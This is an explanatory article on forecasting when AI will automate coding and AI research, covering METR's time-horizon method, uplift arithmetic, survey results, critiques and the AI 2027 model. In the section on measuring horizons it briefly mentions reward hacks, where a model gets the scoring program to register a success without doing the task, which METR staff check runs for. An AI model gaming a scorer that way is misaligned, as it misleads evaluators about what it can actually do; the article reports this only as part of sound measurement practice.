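# Forecasting AI timelines from measurements of uplift and time horizon

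## What is being forecast, and the two measurements

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated milestone. People usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached, but the spread matters too. In summer 2026, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts, put 60% on AI being able to take over coding at a leading AI company by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035. The forecaster assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible, but still left a 20% chance that AI would gain this ability after January 2035 or never.

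Much recent forecasting concerns that milestone and the ones just beyond it, where AI takes over the research as well. These get more attention than the automation of other work because progress may speed up once AI is building better AI. Forecasters try to date these milestones from two measurements of existing systems. Time horizon is roughly the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Uplift is roughly how much AI speeds up the people who use it.

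### Why forecasters turned to measurements

The older way to get a timeline is to ask researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Some of them forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller group answered the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

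The two dates are about seventy years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. Wording may not be the only cause. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the occupations question came after several questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

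The answers also depended on how the question was asked, and this effect is harder to dismiss. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. On the tasks question, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues had no way to tell which was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which produced the much-quoted estimate of 2047.

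The answers can also change quickly. The forecast date for all tasks shifted by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The next survey took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the new dates were 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

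Survey answers shift by decades with the phrasing of the question, so although surveys record what informed people believe, they cannot show whether coding automation is two years away or ten. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Project's current forecasting model, says one reason to build a model is that experts disagree and most seem not to have thought much about forecasting. Recent progress has also weakened the case for relying on surveys. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, had predicted even slower progress.

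### Fixing the milestone

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they are forecasting different things. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that about 22% said it already exists. A few months earlier, an expert panel had given a median date of 2050 for something it also called AGI.

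The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated when most of their fellow panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance by 2050, with the middle half of the distribution running from 2039 to 2065.

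For precise work, the AI Futures Project uses a series of narrower milestones instead of the word AGI. The lowest is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using the AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* turns this into a thought experiment in which a present-day AI project loses its human coders but can run the AI on 5% of its computing power. If the project then moves as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI, the AI is an Automated Coder.

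An Automated Coder may still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill forecasters call research taste. An AI that also matches the best human researcher at this skill is called a Superhuman AI Researcher, and it makes human AI researchers unnecessary. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is more capable still.

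Forecasts for different rungs answer different questions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the Automated Coder, about twenty years before the panel's 2050. Part of that gap reflects disagreement about speed, but a good part comes from the difference between automating one department's programming and outperforming professionals in every office job.

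### Time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, proposed the time horizon measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, a bookkeeper might take five minutes to check a receipt, two hours to reconcile a month's accounts, and a week to close the year. If an AI model gets nearly all the receipts right, half the monthly accounts, and hardly any of the year-end closings, its 50% time horizon is two hours.

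The two hours are how long the task takes the bookkeeper; the model might finish in three minutes. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the measure describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI can run unsupervised. People often confuse the two. Even Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, as meaning that the model can work for at least 16 hours.

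The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate. At 80%, METR put the same model's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That figure also shows how quickly forecasts can become outdated. On April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. METR published the Mythos result on May 8, while the survey was still open.

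### Uplift, and what it is uplift of

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's output per unit of time. If a translator finishes ten pages a day unaided, and fifteen of the same quality when she starts from a machine draft, her uplift is 1.5x. An uplift of 1x means the AI makes no difference, and an uplift below 1x means it slows the person down.

With AI developers there are three quantities to keep apart. Coding uplift covers programming alone. Researcher uplift covers everything a researcher does. Progress acceleration is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than before, and it depends on computing power as well as on people. (Coding uplift itself splits into several quantities once people start taking on tasks that they would have skipped without AI, as METR (2026) showed.)

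Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a test for researcher uplift. Uplift is 4x if a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up to have its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Quadrupling the headcount would be worth much less. The share of code that AI writes doesn't convert neatly into uplift either. AI can write 90% of a company's code without making its researchers anywhere near ten times faster.

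Now suppose that AI makes coding five times faster. Take a researcher with a 40-hour week who spends 20 hours writing code and 20 on other work, such as reading, planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. AI doesn't speed up the other work. Her usual coding now takes 4 hours, so her usual week's work takes 24, and her uplift is 40/24, or 1.67x. Even if coding took no time, her uplift would be only 2x, because the other work would still take 20 hours.

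That calculation holds her mix of tasks fixed, which is probably too strict. With code so cheap, she might keep coding for 20 hours and produce five times as much of it, trying analyses that she would never have bothered with before. The extra code is worth something, though less per line than the code she would have written anyway. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, models this with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

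researcher uplift = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output rises and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. With M = 5 and β = 0.5, researcher uplift is √5, or about 2.24x. The two calculations differ in their elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is 0 in the strict case and 1 in Kwa's formula. Kwa uses β = 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people tell him is reasonable, but he is quite unsure of it. With the same M and β = 0.3, the formula gives 1.6x.

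A faster researcher still has to wait for experiments, and experiments run on a limited stock of chips. Redwood Research's rough guess is that the speed of algorithmic research goes as researcher uplift to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. Better algorithms, on the same guess, account for about two-thirds of AI progress. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which quicker coding does nothing to enlarge. If compute does not change, the 5x shrinks like this:

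| | Fixed mix of tasks | Flexible mix of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | 5x | 5x |
| Researcher uplift | 1.67x | 2.24x |
| Speed of algorithmic research | 1.32x | 1.56x |
| Progress acceleration | 1.22x | 1.37x |

The second decimal place is not meaningful here, because Redwood Research also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and those would give a range of 1.1x to 1.5x in the bottom row.

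Estimates of the discount differ. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a staff survey in which the geometric mean of productivity uplift was about 4x, but it estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than 2x. Anthropic said that reaching 2x would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x. Under Redwood Research's formula, about 5.3x would be enough. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether it and Redwood disagree about how much labour matters when chips are scarce or define uplift differently.

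### Effective compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster could plot horizon or uplift against time and extend the line, but progress depends on inputs that may not keep growing at the same rate. Progress may slow if money, chips or electricity run short, and it may speed up if AI does more of the research. Some models therefore plot capability against effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains its next model with three times the compute, using methods that need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold.

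Defining "the same result" requires a measure of capability, and a single benchmark is a poor one because models soon score close to 100% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the statistics behind standardized exams. When the same models have scores on two benchmarks, those scores show which benchmark is harder. With enough of these overlaps, the method can place easy old benchmarks, hard new ones, and the models themselves on the same scale.

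An ECI value has no meaning by itself, but Epoch AI can convert it into an expected score on a given benchmark. In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project put the frontier at an ECI of 161, rising by 15 points a year. The project assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, so if effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, the ECI rises by the same amount each year.

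Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which draws mostly on internal benchmarks, and its numbers are not comparable with Epoch AI's. At the top of the scale, few existing benchmarks are hard enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview precisely, so that model's AECI score came with wide error bars.

### From a growth rate to a waiting time

Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. METR's 2025 work found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months over six years. Given a current value, a doubling time and a target value, the wait is

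waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / current)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. A horizon of 128 hours, a little over three working weeks, is 64 times as long as one of 2 hours, so reaching it from there takes six doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, that is 42 months. If each takes four months, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the current pace in the spring 2026 update, it is 24 months.

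The formula's result is much less sensitive to errors in the current value and the target than to errors in the growth rate. If every measured horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the result would move by 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at seven months per doubling. This is the basis for METR's remark that a tenfold error shifts arrival dates by only about two years. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally.

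For uplift, the AI Futures Project applies the same formula to uplift minus 1, because 1x means no help at all and only the excess is AI's contribution:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Going from 1.5x to 9x takes the excess from 0.5 to 8, which is four doublings, or two years at a doubling time of six months. Because the excess is the uplift minus 1, small measurement errors matter more when uplift is low. Measuring 1.2x when the true uplift is 1.1x gives an error of one doubling.

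Both versions assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential and the milestone arrives sooner than the formula predicts. In forecasts based on time horizons, this effect can outweigh every other factor. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the single parameter for how difficulty changes from one doubling to the next could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

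## Measuring a model's time horizon

To measure a time horizon, METR builds a set of tasks, times skilled people on them, runs the model several times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is a point on that curve. Several of METR's choices could change a model's horizon by a factor of two or more. But most of them shift every model's horizon in the same direction, so they have much less effect on the doubling time, which is the number forecasters need most.

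### Tasks and human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the full method. Its suite has 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA consists of 66 small decisions from a programmer's day that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. METR needed tasks this short to measure models from before 2023. HCAST contains 97 software tasks that take people one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench contains seven machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

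One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data files, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A program checks each result, which makes repeated testing practical but limits the suite to work with a clear standard of success.

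The human times come mostly from contractors, whom METR calls baseliners. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and average about five years of experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They get the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. But they have never seen the project, so METR advises reading a "two-hour task" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

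How well the people being timed know the code makes a large difference to the measured horizon. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If this small experiment generalizes, a two-hour horizon corresponds to roughly 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time.

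A task's human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours. Failed attempts don't count, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

### From success rates to a horizon

The model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the result of each action. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model on the real ones. It did about eight runs per task in the original paper and has done six per task more recently. Staff then look for runs that ran out of budget and for reward hacks, where the model gets the scoring program to register a success without doing the task properly. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

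Each run ends up as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. For RE-Bench, that is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR then fits a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. METR fits h and β for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Because many tasks are variations on one another, METR gives less weight to each task in a large family so that twenty near-copies don't count as twenty separate tests.

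Suppose a model gets these invented results on a suite with equal numbers of tasks at four lengths:

| Human time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The best fit has h = 2 hours and β = 0.61, so the 50% horizon is two hours, even though no task in the suite is that long. For the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

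The 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, because an 80% chance means odds of four to one. With β = 0.61, the 80% horizon is 2.3 halvings below two hours, or about 25 minutes. The ratio was similar for real models in the original paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at long tasks. In the example, if the success rate on 16-hour tasks rises from 14% to 30% and the other success rates stay the same, the 50% horizon rises to 2.7 hours, but the curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon drops to about 19 minutes.

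Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had already reached an 80% horizon of 25 minutes with half the 50% horizon. METR says that the 80% figure began as something of an afterthought and that a more flexible curve would be better, but it wanted a method people could easily understand.

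The curve also doesn't show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that across METR's data, a model's repeated runs on a task all have the same result 83% of the time. That figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and only length mattered. Running the same task again therefore adds little information, and a more precise horizon estimate mainly requires more tasks.

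### The doubling time

METR gets the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. In the original paper, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The fitted line gives a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days.

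METR used a bootstrap to estimate the confidence interval. Each round draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within them, then runs of those tasks, allowing repeats, and recalculates everything. The spread of results over 10,000 rounds shows how much they depend on which tasks happened to be in the suite. By this test, each model's horizon is quite uncertain, but most of the error is common to all the models. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for their length, every model looks better. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon.

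Time horizons have been doubling faster. The doubling time estimated from 2024 models was already 143 days. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) applied the same procedure to METR's expanded January 2026 suite and found a doubling time of about four months, though four differently shaped trends fit the data equally well. METR's November 2026 update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means horizons grow tenfold per year, compared with a little more than threefold at a doubling time of seven months.

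The seven-month figure is an average over six years, and growth in most of those years was slower than it has been recently. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January data, puts growth at about 3x a year before 2024 and about 10x a year since. The measurements alone cannot settle whether to extrapolate from the long average or the recent pace.

### Later suites and measured horizons

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. The update removed some flawed tasks and added new ones, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR also switched to Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

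Not all the revisions were small. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to a summary of METR's note in 4o4-ai's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

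*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists several of the horizons on METR's chart as of April 2026, and the table adds three other models. The figures for o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from the original suite, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | | Lee |
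| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | | Lee |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | upper end above 20 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours | METR |

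METR's series of time horizon measurements on this suite ends with Claude Mythos Preview. The series was never a complete record of the best models, because METR has limited staff and skips some releases. Its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a time horizon estimate.

### Saturation

By spring 2026 METR's task suite was almost too easy to measure the best models. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the suite has none long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%, so METR has to estimate that length by extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

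Here is how badly this can go. Imagine ten tasks of about 16 hours at the top of a suite, and hold β at 0.6. A model that solves five of them has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. With six, the formula gives 26 hours, with seven it gives 43, with eight it gives 79, and with nine it gives just over 200. A model that solves all ten has no upper limit at all. One lucky run of tasks can turn a horizon of two days into one of several weeks. (The shorter tasks would restrain a real fit somewhat, but not by much.)

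The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 has this lopsided shape: the estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. The upper end, 66 hours, is more than twice as long as any task in the suite. The interval covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the latest doubling time. METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

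The data was thin before that too. Goel (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which the suite had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so an AI company could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of models and on similar trends in other datasets. That reasonably defends the long-run trend, but it does little to support any one model's score or a growth rate fitted to the last few models.

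The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but these are expensive because several people have to spend days attempting each one, and if the earlier success rate is a guide, half of those attempts will fail. One METR researcher, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doubted whether new tasks of the same kind could keep up with AI progress at all. By February 2026, AI agents had made respectable attempts at a few very well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

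On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new task suite, TH2, and a capability index, MCI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include some that should take people far longer than any in the old suite, and some more open-ended ones that call for judgment. An index like the ECI has an advantage once human completion times become hard to collect, because it doesn't need them.

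### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's curve treats the step from 3 minutes to 30 as equal to the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because each multiplies the human time by ten. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption on the Time Horizon 1.1 data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They kept the logistic form but allowed difficulty to depend on human time in a more flexible way:

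p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α − β f(log₂ t))))

Here α is the AI's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. METR in effect assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never slope downwards. All the AIs share the same f. Earlier work for METR fitted a separate spline to each AI, which did not improve predictions.

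They built a second version using item-response theory, a statistical method for analyzing exams, which the ECI also draws on. This version gives each task its own difficulty, based on the task's length, with adjustments for its family and for the task itself. It also accounts for how repeated runs of the same task tend to agree.

The fitted f was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. This means that for an AI, a half-hour task in this suite was not much harder than a two-minute one. A small gain in ability was therefore enough to raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, and a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

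To test the flexible curves, Nguyen and Fithian left out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results from the rest. Both versions of the curves scored better than a straight-line fit on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the methods give nearly the same estimates, so the correction barely changes the recent horizons that forecasters start from.

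The trend also survives. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability scores α, which involve no conversion to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore tracks ability, as these models define it, very well, but the labels in minutes are off in the middle of the vertical axis.

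The finding matters more for longer tasks, because f may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. If it has another flat stretch, say from one to two weeks, horizons will jump from one week to two without much improvement in the models. A steep stretch would make horizons stall while the models kept improving. A straight-line fit would miss either stretch, but plotting each task's difficulty against its human time would reveal it. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing such plots alongside the horizons, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks.

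### Errors in the human times

METR's bootstrap accounts for the choice of tasks, but it treats each task's human time as exactly known. Those times come from about four attempts per task, some of which fail. METR uses an expert's estimate for tasks without usable human times, and the share of such tasks has grown from about 12% (21 of about 170) in the original suite to 29% in Time Horizon 1.1.

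*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, included this uncertainty when calculating the horizons, which made their confidence intervals 14% wider. Systematic error had a larger effect. If all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3.

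Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase makes sense because someone who works on a task for six hours and fails would probably need longer than that to finish it, and METR's average leaves out failed attempts. Harder tasks have more of them, so their recorded times are too short.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too low by the same factor, correcting them moves each point on the chart up by the same distance and leaves the slope of the line unchanged. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the latest pace.

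An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of this kind that he could not test, which is that METR had stronger baseliners on its harder tasks. If so, the long tasks would have taken ordinary engineers longer than METR recorded, recent models' true horizons would be further ahead of older models', and the true doubling time would be shorter. He has asked METR for the data that would settle the question.

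### Witkin's objections

In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects to the people who set the human times and to the tasks.

The HCAST team recruited 140 baseliners, mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees, and they made 563 attempts. Witkin divides the 286 successful attempts by the 97 HCAST tasks in the suite and gets about three per task, with some people supplying times for several tasks. He thinks it is unscientific to generalize from three acquaintances of METR to software engineers as a whole.

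Witkin is right about the individual times. Three people cannot establish how long a task takes engineers in general, and the factor of 2.3 gives some idea of the possible error. But using a small sample of METR's contacts would bias the trend only if it distorted the times for long tasks differently from those for short ones, and Witkin doesn't show that it did. One possible distortion is that stronger baseliners did the harder tasks, but that would mean METR had underestimated the rate of progress.

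Witkin also objects that baseliners were paid by the hour, at $50 to $100, so they earned more by working slowly. METR partly offset this with bonuses. A baseliner who succeeded got half their hourly rate times the average time people took on the task, and the fastest got an additional bonus of twice that. On a task that took four hours on average, someone earning $80 an hour would get $160 for succeeding and another $320 for being the fastest. Working an extra hour would earn them $80 but might forfeit the $320. Each task had only a few competitors, so the bonus probably did encourage people to hurry, although someone who was already well behind had good reason to take their time.

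Witkin's criticism of the tasks rests mostly on limitations that METR itself acknowledges. A program does the scoring, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely tight, single mistakes are seldom fatal, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 such factors of "messiness", and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

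That 30% figure is from early 2025, when the best horizons were under two hours, so it is weak evidence about current models. Kwa and colleagues' main reply is that models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This is decent evidence that realism affects the length of the time horizon more than its growth rate. However, the tasks had to be scored automatically, which limits how messy they can be, and real jobs are a good deal messier.

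Contamination is a harder problem, because about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. If newer models have memorized more of this material than older ones did, the measured doubling time will be too short. METR's best evidence against a large effect is its experiment on issues from its own repositories. These issues were not public, and models still did about as well as contractor times predicted, though the experiment used only a small set of tasks.

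METR's defenders also point out that other benchmarks show exponential growth. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, horizons again grew exponentially. They doubled about every 70 days, faster than the 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the human times partly explain the difference. Annotators estimated how long the problems would take maintainers who know the code, and may have set the times too low for the easier problems.

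METR later found similar trends in other domains, at very different absolute levels. Answering a reader at Transformer, Witkin objected that many of the human times in those datasets are annotators' guesses, that the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies train heavily for all of these benchmarks. He has a point that the datasets are not independent checks on the trend. The SWE-bench problems, for instance, come from large open-source projects, so they cannot rule out contamination. A twofold disagreement about the doubling time is also far larger than anything in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, so the choice of tasks may affect the trend more than errors in timing the people who do them.

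## From a time-horizon trend to a date

To get a date from the time-horizon trend, a forecaster has to choose which period to fit, what shape of curve to extend, and how long a horizon counts as the milestone. METR's data help somewhat in choosing the period and much less in choosing the shape. They don't help in choosing the milestone, because nobody has yet measured the horizon of an AI that could replace a company's programmers.

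### The arithmetic

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If coding counts as automated once an AI can do tasks that take a person a work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold from 16 hours, which is about 7 doublings (log₂ 125). At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that would take 25 months and put the milestone in spring 2028. At the older figure of seven months, it would take 49 months, until spring 2030.

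Now suppose a work-month (167 hours) is enough. Reaching it takes 3.4 more doublings, which is 12 months at the recent pace and 24 at the long-run average. A forecaster who requires a work-year and trusts the recent pace therefore gets almost the same date as one who requires a work-month and trusts the long-run average.

The date also depends on the success rate the milestone requires. The same model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, so a work-year horizon at that success rate is 9.3 doublings away, which would take 34 or 65 months, depending on the doubling time.

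### Doublings that get quicker

Superexponential growth shortens the wait. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction d of the time of the one before, and the first takes T, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If d = 0.9 and T = 3.6 months, the second doubling takes 3.24 months, the third takes 2.92, and the seven doublings to a work-year take 19 months instead of 25. As n grows, dⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches T / (1 − d), which is ten times T, or 36 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 36 months, so the horizon is infinite by the end of them. This means the AI's success rate doesn't drop below the chosen level for tasks of any length.

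The table gives the wait in months from a 16-hour horizon.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant 3.6 months | Constant 7 months | Shrinking from 3.6 months | Shrinking from 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 | 24 | 11 | 21 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 | 49 | 19 | 36 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 37 | 72 | 24 | 46 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | never | 36 | 70 |

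The required horizon matters less if doubling times shrink. Raising it from one work-month to ten work-years delays the forecast date by 25 months if every doubling takes 3.6 months, but by only 13 months if each doubling is faster than the last.

However, d matters a great deal, and small differences in it are hard to see in the data. With d = 0.99, the seven doublings take 24 months, too close to 25 to tell apart, and the horizon becomes infinite only after 30 years. With d = 0.8, it becomes infinite after 18 months.

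### The model behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind accompanied AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence about a year later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the early 2027 date. Its milestone, the superhuman coder, is more demanding than the Automated Coder. To reach it, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each thirty times as fast as its best engineer.

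Their simpler model extends METR's trend. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven-month average and some faster recent estimates. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth with d = 0.9, and 10% to growth that slows down. The model then adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than the ones they have released.

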